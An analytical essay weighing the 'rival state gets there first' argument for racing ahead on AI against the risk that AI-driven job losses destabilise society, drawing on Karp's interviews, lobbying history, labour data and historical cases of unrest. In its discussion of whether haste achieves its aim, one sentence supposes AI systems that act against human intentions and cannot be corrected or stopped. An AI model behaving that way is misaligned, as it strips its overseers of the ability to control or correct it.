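# AI, social collapse and the fear that a rival state gets there first

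## What do the two claims say, and who makes them?

Two fears shape the argument over how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should advance. One is that a country that develops and deploys AI quickly could destabilise its own society by taking away jobs, trust or working institutions. The other, the rival-first claim, is that a rival state might acquire the most powerful AI first, which some people think would be worse than the social harm of moving fast at home. In most versions the country is the United States and the rival is China. Some people in the industry hold both fears, although the first is a reason to slow down and the second a reason to hurry. The clearest example is Alex Karp, co-founder and chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces, government agencies and businesses.

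Karp expressed both fears on the business channel CNBC on 5 June 2025. Asked about employment, he said AI could add to the American workforce, but only if the industry worked very hard at it. Otherwise, he said, the country would face "deep societal upheavals" that many in its elite were ignoring (Ma, 2025). Apparently in the same appearance, he called AI dangerous and said that "either we win or China will win", according to a CNBC article reposted by Newsio (2025).

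In November 2025 Karp went further on *The Axios Show*, an interview programme. According to Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged*, he said AI could lead to dysfunction and even violence if workers at all levels did not share in the gains. He named "social instability" as the main danger, giving the example of populist movements that want the government to run grocery stores. On surveillance he acknowledged "huge dangers" but told viewers that they would have "far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". Those remarks come from Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning*, a hostile piece that quotes him at length. When the interviewer asked twice what could go wrong with AI, Karp talked about China both times.

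Karp made his starkest version of the argument on CNBC on 12 March 2026. He said AI would "disrupt every aspect of our society", according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn’t Support Regime Change Wars*. He said it would take economic power from humanities-trained voters, who are largely Democrats, and give it to working-class voters with vocational training, who are often men. He called the technologies "dangerous societally" and said that the "only justification you could possibly have" was that adversaries would otherwise build them and subject Americans to their rule of law. The wording of those last two quotations comes from two minor sites that agree with each other, in Rude Vulture's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Predicts AI Will Shift Political Power* and a repost of *Palantir CEO Says AI Will Take Power Away From Democratic Voters* (2026).

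An interview he gave to Fortune on the same day is better evidence that he meant it. He told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints on such products if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build them. He was talking about military uses, for which he wanted the Pentagon to have "wide license". But even Karp does not think that competition with China excuses everything, since he was "totally in favor" of limits on American agencies working at home and proposed that Silicon Valley companies agree on them jointly.

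Palantir profits when governments accept the rival-first claim. It is a key software supplier to the Department of Defense and, as Mathews reported in March 2026, the main channel through which the department had been using Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model. Palantir has won up to $10 billion in defence contracts, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the history of the claim and the lobbying behind it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has paid the company nearly $122 million over three years, according to *Big Tech says the quiet part out loud*, an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir argued in a short manifesto of April 2026 that Silicon Valley's engineers owe their country a "moral debt", which they should repay by helping the defence industry preserve the West's advantage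 over its adversaries.

His warnings about society match Palantir's commercial interests less closely. Fortune (2026) reported that he was still giving them in June 2026, when he said of public anger at executives who blame AI for layoffs, "That fire is going to consume us." The article also reported that Palantir itself planned to cut staff while aiming for ten times the revenue.

### What would count as collapse

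People use the word "collapse" loosely in arguments about AI, but the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined it more precisely in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) as a society's rapid loss of a large part of an established level of social and political complexity. By complexity he meant the number and variety of a society's parts and the arrangements that hold them together, such as specialised trades, ranks, courts, tax collectors, trade routes and a central authority whose orders reach outlying regions. That level of complexity must have lasted more than a generation or two, and the loss must take no more than a few decades. He counted slower or smaller losses as decline. The end of the western Roman Empire is a familiar example of collapse.

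For a modern country, that means a rapid and lasting loss of the ability to keep order, to feed and pay people, and to govern. Most of what people fear from AI is milder. Social instability covers unrest, political violence, surges of extremism and failing public trust, all of which societies have recovered from. A recession destroys income and jobs while institutions keep working, and even a depression can leave them intact. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, but the country still held elections, ran courts and collected taxes. Ma reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. That alone would not be a collapse by Tainter's criterion. Human extinction differs from collapse because a collapse leaves survivors who can rebuild.

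On this scale, everything Karp has described is instability rather than collapse. Publicly owned grocery stores, for example, are not a loss of complexity (if anything they add an institution). Many Americans might accept a decade of angry politics to avoid foreign domination, so the rival-first claim looks strong if instability is the only risk at home. It looks much weaker if the risk is real collapse, however bad the rival is, because a country that cannot keep order or pay people cannot keep chip supplies, power stations and research laboratories running either, and so would lose its position in AI. The argument for hurrying therefore works only for people who expect the damage at home to stop well short of collapse.

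### The argument in four premises

People who argue for hurrying use the term "frontier AI" for the most capable systems at a given time. A country's lead is how far its best systems are ahead of another country's. Analysts usually give it in months. With a six-month lead, the rival's best system today is about as good as the leader's best was six months ago. Racing means developing and deploying AI as fast as possible to stay ahead, and accepting extra risk to do it. Pacing means deliberately slowing work at the frontier without stopping it, which Amodei has since argued for.

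Speakers rarely set the rival-first argument out in full. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Restraint at home would cost the country its lead.
2. The lead would give the rival great and lasting power.
3. The rival's use of that power would be worse than the social harm of moving fast.
4. Moving fast does not itself bring about the rival's victory, or something worse.

If all four hold, a government should accept the social harm and hurry. Take any one away and the conclusion no longer follows.

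If restraint would not lose the lead, a government can have its safeguards and stay ahead too. Karp's remarks do not address this possibility. He told Fortune it was a fact that America's adversaries will build AI products for war, and he may well be right, but a rival can build AI and remain behind. A country that is twelve months ahead and spends three of them on safety tests is still nine months ahead, provided the follower does not speed up. Some kinds of restraint, such as retraining displaced workers or limiting what the police may do with AI, need not delay the development of better models.

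A country could also lead in AI without gaining lasting power from it. Countries have led in aircraft or electric cars for years without dominating others. People who think AI is different usually expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They expect the first state to have it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a superiority large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The claim "Either we win or China will win" rests on something like this assumption. It leaves out the possibility that both countries have strong AI and neither dominates.

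The premise about the rival's use of its power compares life under the rival's rules with the upheaval at home, but Karp does not estimate how bad either would be. His line about "far fewer rights" covers only life under the rival's rules. It also leaves open how far a Chinese lead would reach into American life, such as whether Americans would lose export markets or live under Chinese law.

The remaining premise, that hurrying would achieve its aim, gets the least attention, and it could be wrong. The leader might skip tests and lose control of its systems, which would then act against human intentions without anyone being able to correct or stop them. The rival might gain much of the leader's progress through distillation, which means training its own models on the outputs of a stronger one. Or upheaval at home might weaken the country's ability to compete. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino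 Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report that officials in Washington keep asking them who is winning the race between the United States and China. They answer, "Artificial intelligence is winning," in a passage that Transformer quotes.

The argument needs all four premises, which makes it weaker than it sounds. If someone thinks each is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A defender can fairly reply that a disaster need not be certain to be worth insuring against, and that a modest chance of permanent subjection could outweigh a larger chance of a bad decade. The argument then depends on both odds and stakes, and the other side can apply the same reasoning to a modest chance of losing control of AI.

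The four premises don't name a country, either, so an official in Beijing can treat the United States as the rival and reach the same conclusion. Each government's haste then confirms the other's fear. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and both end up worse off.

### How the claim spread in Washington

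Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology executives were voicing the same fear within a year. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned in 2018, while testifying to the Senate about the misuse of his users' data, that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence officials and contractors followed. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending.

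The most quoted version of the claim comes from a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that "China wins global dominance" and the West does not. By then, officials in the Biden administration were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. According to Transformer, three ideas had become popular among them: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate for good. Together, these ideas supply the premise about lasting power. The administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and keeping control of that access became the core of its strategy. Amodei made a similar case in 2024, arguing that a coalition of democracies should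 scale up AI quickly and deny rivals the chips. So did Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

In January 2025, the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Wang was then running Scale AI, which had a $249 million Pentagon contract. The advertisement read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Trump had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks, his AI adviser, justified that decision by pointing to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance.

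Many of Biden's officials took "winning" to mean reaching AGI first. Under Trump, the meaning changed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The two definitions lead to opposite policies on chips. Anthropic wants tight export controls so that America wins, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by selling to the world. The change also weakens the case for accepting great social harm, because a country that loses a large share of the world market can later win it back.

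The claim persisted nonetheless. In 2026 Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel with two Chinese scientists. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

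### Who pays for the claim, and whether that matters

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Transformer's article gives many examples of people trying this. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, on the grounds that it would let China take the lead. The American Edge Project, a lobby group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements on the same theme in 2025. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz then launched a political fund, Leading the Future,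 which raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, as had Karp personally.

This is good evidence that companies use the claim to get things they also want for other reasons. It is weaker evidence about what the money achieved, and weaker still about whether the speakers believe what they say. The closest to a case of bad faith is from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Transformer took the story from The New Yorker, and one official's judgement does not show what Altman thought at the time. Transformer grants that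 some advocates are sincere.

Even if every one of them were a cynic, the rival-first claim could still be true. A speaker's interest affects how much a listener can learn from hearing him. After hearing a claim, the listener should multiply the prior odds that it is true by the chance that the speaker would assert it if it were true, then divide by the chance that he would assert it if it were false. Suppose the head of a defence contractor would have a 95% chance of warning about China if the danger were real and a 90% chance if it were not. A listener who initially thought the danger 50% likely should then move to about 51%. Karp's warnings about China deserve roughly that much weight as testimony. His admission that AI is "dangerous societally" deserves somewhat more because fewer people selling AI would volunteer it, although a product that sounds dangerous can also sound indispensable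 to an army.

The same caution applies to critics of the race story. Transformer's main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also paid for some of the think-tank work that shaped Biden's chip policy; the article discloses the tie. Its author has also co-written a paper against the race story. The article carries weight because anyone can check parts of it, such as its reading of Chinese policy documents. China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI once, cautiously, as something to explore. But public plans can leave out what a government most wants, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, have all said they want to build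 AGI.

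## Could job losses from AI break a society?

Several things have to happen in turn before job losses from AI can cause a society to collapse. AI has to replace workers faster than they can find other work. Their incomes, spending and tax payments have to fall far enough to hurt everyone else. The people who lose out have to turn to protest or to extremist parties. Finally, the state has to fail to respond, either because it cannot pay or because its leaders choose not to. Each step makes the next more likely, but the process can stop at any of them.

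The best-known account of the early steps is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that the financial research firm Citrini Research and a co-author, Alap Shah, published in February 2026. It takes the form of a fictional memo from June 2028, and its preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the plot in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Employers spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. Well-paid workers who had looked like safe borrowers stop paying their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts because their clients now use AI to write their software. By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen by 38%.

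Investors had some reason to listen to the firm's founder, James van Geelen, who claimed his own portfolio had gained more than 200% since May 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Shares fell in the week the essay spread. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht (2026) complained that people had panicked over a blog post. The economist Paul Krugman made the same point in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, recalling listeners who mistook Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion for news. Yet the scenario in the essay ends in only a severe recession. American unemployment reached 10.0% in October 2009, and the country's institutions survived. The essay is useful mainly because it sets out a specific mechanism, which economists could then criticize step by step.

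### Is AI replacing workers?

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that unemployment might reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, or by the middle of 2030 at the latest. In November 2026, the American rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). The labour force was about 170.5 million people, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed. The rate would reach 10% if about 10 million more people lost their jobs, and 20% if about 27 million more did.

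The rest of the November figures were worse, though little in them points to AI. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. Unemployment fell partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000 in a month. That could in principle hide displacement, since people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. But the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job also fell, by 547,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), which is evidence against hidden displacement. Economists suggested that the labour force shrank because of retirement and tighter immigration.

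For the moment, the AI boom is also creating manual work. Spending on data-centre construction nearly doubled in a year to an annual rate of $105.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Partly as a result, factories and construction firms together added 196,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, after both had cut staff in 2025.

National totals can hide falling employment in one group, however, and the best evidence of displacement concerns young people in office jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP. They found no widespread displacement across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed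 ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, published charts showing the same split within individual occupations, where older workers' employment held steady or grew while young workers' employment fell. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the gap was growing by about half a percentage point a month.

The 19% is a shortfall against other young workers, and employers can cause it without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. It also concerns a small part of the workforce. If three million people of that age would otherwise hold such jobs, and every missing job leaves someone unemployed, then 19% is 570,000 people, or about a third of one percent of the labour force. If the gap kept growing at the same pace, it would reach about 43% by June 2030. That would be close to another of Amodei's 2025 forecasts,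 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, but it would add less than one percentage point to the national unemployment rate. For his national figures to come true, AI would have to displace experienced workers too, and the payroll data so far contain no sign of that.

Economists disagree about whether AI explains even the young workers' gap. Junior hiring began to fall about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, David Deming of Harvard says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He suspects remote work is the cause, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do from home. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that graduates' position had already been worsening for years by September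 2023, when only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to do work exposed to AI, according to Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune that the pattern remained after he excluded the whole technology sector and after he separated out the effects of remote work. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), his team acknowledged in a February 2026 follow-up that AI's effects might have begun as late as 2024, and that other changes at the time of ChatGPT's release could explain the divergence. The later date makes the claim easier to believe, because a technology that few firms used in 2022 cannot have caused that year's fall in hiring. But remote work does little to explain why the gap kept widening until 2026, since the share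 of work that Americans do from home has been roughly stable since 2023. AI probably now accounts for part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

The damage to graduates is moderate. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) puts unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at a little over 5% and calls this a change but not a "job apocalypse".

### How fast could displacement spread?

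A society can absorb many job losses if they come slowly. If AI eliminated 20 million American jobs over twenty years, a million people a year would need new work, while employers hire about five million people every month. If it eliminated them over three years, nearly seven million people a year would need new work, many of them from the same occupations and competing for the same vacancies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI will change work slowly in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Invention can be very fast, but adoption depends on how quickly habits, company procedures and laws change. Factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity. In a steam-powered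 factory, one engine drove every machine through a single shaft, and replacing the engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the building and retrained the staff. The essay also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, over decades, many jobs will become the work of specifying and supervising what AI does.

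Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, made a similar argument against the Citrini scenario, as Lichtenberg reports. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and an AI that improves itself would not necessarily spread any faster. Surveys in early 2026 showed daily use of AI at work to be "unexpectedly stable". Employers were advertising 11% more jobs for software engineers than a year before. Flight added that if firms automated office work as fast as the scenario requires, they would bid up the price of computing power until people were again cheaper than machines for some tasks. A study by the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution, covered in Money, found that nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, the mix of occupations in America was changing no faster than in earlier waves of technology.

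These are good reasons to doubt a crash by 2028, but weaker reasons to expect a transition lasting decades. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to use electricity, whereas AI arrives through computers that office workers already have. A firm can also stop hiring beginners without reorganising anything, and the payroll data seem to show this happening. A rise in advertisements for software engineers does not help a 23-year-old if every job requires experience. A government that wants its country to stay ahead of rivals will usually also want its firms to adopt AI quickly, which will shorten the time people have to adjust.

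### From lost wages to a slump

The Citrini essay uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but whose proceeds go to the owners of computing power and never reach ordinary shoppers. Flight objected that somebody always receives the income. Higher productivity lowers prices, so wages buy more, and firms reinvest their profits, distribute them to shareholders or pay tax on them. He argued that demand could collapse as the essay describes only if income from work collapsed altogether and the owners of capital spent nothing.

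He is right that the money does not vanish, but a recession could follow if owners promptly spend or invest less of it than workers used to spend. Suppose AI displaces 6% of workers, and they earned one and a half times the average wage. They earned 9% of all wages, so if wages make up 60% of national income, about 5.4% of national income moves from workers to owners. If the workers used to spend 90 cents of each dollar and the owners promptly spend or invest 50, demand falls by 40 cents for each dollar moved, or about 2.2% of national income. That is roughly half the fall in American output during the recession of 2007–2009. Shops and builders that lose customers would then lay off their own workers, making the fall larger, while unemployment benefits and lower interest rates would make it smaller.

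The economist Noah Smith gave most weight to those remedies. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, he argued that AI may take people's jobs but probably won't crash the economy, and that governments know how to deal with a crash if one comes. Conditions at the end of 2026 support him. American consumer prices were rising at 3.8% a year in October, according to Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026), and investors expected the central bank to raise interest rates to between 4% and 4.25%. The country's problem was too much spending, the opposite of the spiral in the essay, and its central bank would have ample room to cut rates if spending fell.

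A long squeeze on wages is harder to dismiss than a crash. In Britain during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who had described it. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it as a more plausible version of Citrini's worry. Lichtenberg also reports that analysts at the Bank of America Institute noted in February 2026 that recent productivity gains had gone to profits while labour's share of American GDP fell. Allen thinks the present pause began in the early 1970s, long before AI could have caused it. Central banks have no standard remedy for such a squeeze, because spending never collapses and there is no obvious moment to declare an emergency.

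Governments could lose revenue too. The American federal government gets about 85% of its revenue from personal income tax and payroll taxes, most of it on pay, and only about a tenth from taxes on company profits. If 5.4% of national income moved from wages taxed at 30% to profits taxed at 20%, the treasury would lose about half a percent of national income just as its spending on benefits rose. Congress could make up that loss by taxing profits more. A country that buys its AI from abroad would have a harder time, because it would lose wages and the tax on them while the profits arose in another country. Supporters of the rival-first claim could fairly cite this as a reason to own the technology, although it would justify being among the leaders and not necessarily being first.

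### From lost jobs to unrest

The best-measured case of machines causing violence is the Captain Swing riots in the English countryside. In the early nineteenth century, farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, labourers and craftsmen smashed machines, burned property and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also helped cause the riots, so *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) examines how much the machines themselves contributed.

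Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines recorded in official farming surveys, and counted riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without. That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers already looked dangerous. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil. The early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so soil affected whether farmers bought machines regardless of the mood of local labourers. Parishes entirely on heavy clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy clay, and they also had fewer riots in 1830. Before the machines spread, clay had made no difference to unrest.

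By this method, one extra machine led to about 6.5 extra riots over the next three years, while the simple comparison gives less than 0.4. The paper attributes the difference largely to patchy records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had ever advertised one. Even so, the estimate's direction is more trustworthy than its size, because changing the method increases it seventeenfold.

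The link between machines and riots was also much weaker where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, it was about a third as strong as in the rest. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which poor families used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, since they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples. For AI, this implies that the availability of other work matters as much as the number of jobs lost. A displaced thresher could walk to a cotton town and take unskilled work, but a displaced junior accountant needs an occupation that AI has not also entered.

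None of this endangered the British state. The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But according to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, people in the affected areas adopted new technology and filed patents more slowly for decades afterwards. The abstract and conclusions of the published version leave this result out, so it is tentative. If it is right, a country that rushes past its workers' objections to keep a technological lead might end up progressing more slowly.

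In modern democracies, people who lose from technology can vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied how these people voted in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). A person's current job is a poor guide to their exposure to robots, because a welder replaced by a robot may now drive a taxi. The researchers instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market before robots arrived, then combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. In the working paper *We Were The Robots* (2019), they also used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, to rule out local politics as the cause of both robot adoption and voting.

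People more exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. Bocconi University, where the three authors worked, reports a gap of 3.5 percentage points between someone a quarter of the way up the exposure scale and someone three quarters of the way up, when average support for such parties was about 5%. Inkstick's *The Italian Job Part II* quotes a smaller figure from the paper, 2.8 points on a base of 4.8%, which seems to come from comparing actual votes with an estimate of how people would have voted without automation. Both effects are large for parties of that size, but the great majority of exposed workers still voted for someone else or didn't vote.

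When automation threatens jobs, the workers who move to the political right are mostly those who keep theirs. *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024) reviews research by Thomas Kurer on Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Workers who had lost or left routine jobs were 6% to 15% more likely not to vote, and those who did vote leaned left. Workers who had kept their routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. The Institute for the Future of Work likewise distinguishes people who fear a decline from people already in hardship, who tend towards apathy. A wave of AI layoffs could therefore have its main political effect on the far larger number of people who still have jobs but expect to lose them.

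Governments can reduce this effect. Jacobs and colleagues cite work by Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas, who compared European countries and found that rising unemployment increased support for the far right only where benefits and legal protection against dismissal were weak. These countries differ in many other ways, so the protections may not explain the result. America is closer to the weakly protected group. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* cites evidence that workers threatened by technology become more supportive of social protection and redistribution.

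### From unrest to breakdown

Most of this research concerns farm labourers, factory hands and clerks, but AI seems to be affecting graduates first. Structural-demographic theory, which tries to explain political breakdown, gives special importance to educated people who fail to get the positions they wanted. The theory began with Jack Goldstone, an American sociologist, who used it in 1991 to explain the English and French revolutions, among others. Its main advocate today is Peter Turchin, who studied animal populations before he turned to history. The theory holds that a state breaks down when three pressures coincide. The first is popular hardship, which Turchin measures by wages relative to output per person, along with the share of people who live in cities and the share in their twenties. The second is a surplus of elites, meaning that more people have the wealth, education or ambition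 for high positions than there are positions. The third is state fiscal distress, meaning high public debt relative to GDP combined with distrust of government.

Turchin multiplies the three:

political stress = popular hardship × elite competition × state fiscal distress

Because the index multiplies its three pressures, stress rises to about 3.4 times its old level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) if each pressure rises by half, but only by half if hardship alone does. A government that halves its fiscal distress can cancel a doubling of hardship. The index has no natural units, though, and no agreed level at which a state fails, so it can show that pressure is rising but not how close a country is to breaking.

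Surplus elites matter because poor people seldom overthrow governments by themselves. Disappointed members of the educated class give them leaders, organisation and a programme (Robespierre and Lenin had both trained as lawyers). If AI closes off entry to law, finance, software and the media, more people will have expensive degrees and no position. Karp expects these same people to lose economic power. AI could raise all three pressures at once, by holding down wages, leaving graduates without positions and moving income to where the treasury taxes it less. That is the best argument that AI could do more harm than earlier machines, which mostly displaced people with little influence. The argument has limits even within the theory, because not every graduate seeks power, and one who accepts a lower-paid job in a hospital or a school does not become a revolutionary.

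Turchin's record as a forecaster is better than most. In a 2010 letter to the journal *Nature*, he predicted that instability in the United States and western Europe would grow and peak around 2020. Ten years later, he and Andrey Korotayev counted demonstrations and riots in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries and found that both had increased sharply. In 2020 millions of Americans protested after the police killing of George Floyd, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol.

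This is still a single success for a broad prediction, judged by the man who made it. He wrote just after the worst financial crisis in eighty years, when many people without a theory of history expected trouble. Protest also increased in much of the rest of the world during the 2010s, which suggests that smartphones, social media or the crisis itself might explain the rise equally well. He forecast instability, and none of these states lost the ability to govern, so his success is not evidence about the theory's last step, from riots to breakdown.

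Many historians object to looking for general laws of history. Robert Darnton, a historian of France, has written that most of his profession stopped believing in such laws after a century of failed grand theories. Critics also question the evidence. Records of wages and elites before 1800 are thin, researchers have wide freedom in deciding who counts as elite, and with only a few revolutions to study, it is easy to find a formula that fits them all. Turchin has responded by collecting very large historical databases, but these have had problems too. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a paper on religion that he had co-written, after critics showed that the team had treated missing evidence about early societies as evidence of absence. The stress index doesn't depend on that paper, but the same kind of mistake is possible wherever old records are scarce. Turchin's theory is best used as a list of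 things that make unrest dangerous, with little trust placed in the index he gets by multiplying them.

### What the Depression did to two countries

The Great Depression is a test of the last step, because two industrial democracies had higher unemployment than Amodei has forecast, with very different political results. Unemployment reached around 30% in Germany in 1932 and peaked at about 25% in the United States. In the 1932 US presidential election, the Socialist and Communist candidates together won less than 3% of the vote. In Germany, the Nazi party's share rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, when the Communists took another 14%, and within a year the country was a dictatorship.

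One large difference between Germany and the United States was policy. Heinrich Brüning, the German chancellor from 1930 to 1932, cut public spending and salaries and raised taxes by emergency decree while the economy shrank. Franklin Roosevelt took office in the United States in March 1933 and spent heavily on relief. By the following winter, one federal programme employed about four million people.

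In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Gregori Galofré-Vilà, Christopher Meissner, Martin McKee and David Stuckler tested whether the German cuts increased the Nazi vote. They compared about a thousand districts over the four elections between 1930 and 1933. The Nazi vote was higher where spending cuts and tax rises went deeper. The same was true of neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets. Places with deeper cuts also had higher death rates, and those places swung further to the Nazis. A 2017 version of the paper estimated that the Nazi vote was 2 to 5 percentage points higher in a district where austerity was one standard deviation deeper than average, which means deeper than in about five districts out of six.

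That is too little to explain the party's rise, but it could have mattered in a close election. In March 1933 the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote and their nationalist allies 8%, so losing two points would have left them with hardly any majority. But Hitler was already chancellor, and his stormtroopers were beating up opponents during the campaign, so he might well have taken full power with fewer votes.

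The same research found that unemployment itself was associated more with votes for the Communists than for the Nazis. Similarly, modern workers who lose their jobs behave differently from those who fear losing them. However, *Climate of Hate*, a study of the modern German far right, reviews older work that did link unemployment to Nazi votes, and one paper that found the link in 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930.

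Germany and America also differed in more than their budgets. The German republic was barely a decade old when the slump began. It had lost a war, suffered hyperinflation in 1923 and owed reparations, and many of its judges and officers had never accepted it. German workers had national unemployment insurance from 1927, which Americans lacked, so a welfare state doesn't guarantee stability if the government cuts it when people need it most. The economic historian Knut Borchardt argued that Brüning had little choice, because nobody would lend to Germany. If he was right, surviving a slump depends less on wise leaders than on whether the state can still borrow in an emergency. Being unable to do so is roughly what Turchin means by fiscal distress.

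A country with successful AI has an advantage here that neither government had in 1932. In the Depression output collapsed, so there was less to share. If AI replaces workers because it does their jobs more cheaply, output rises, and the economy has the means to compensate the people who lose out. Whether a government taxes and redistributes the gains is a political question, and companies that have grown rich on AI will have a strong interest in the answer. Help could also come late. In America the worst of the slump lasted more than three years before Washington paid for relief on a large scale.

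### Which links hold

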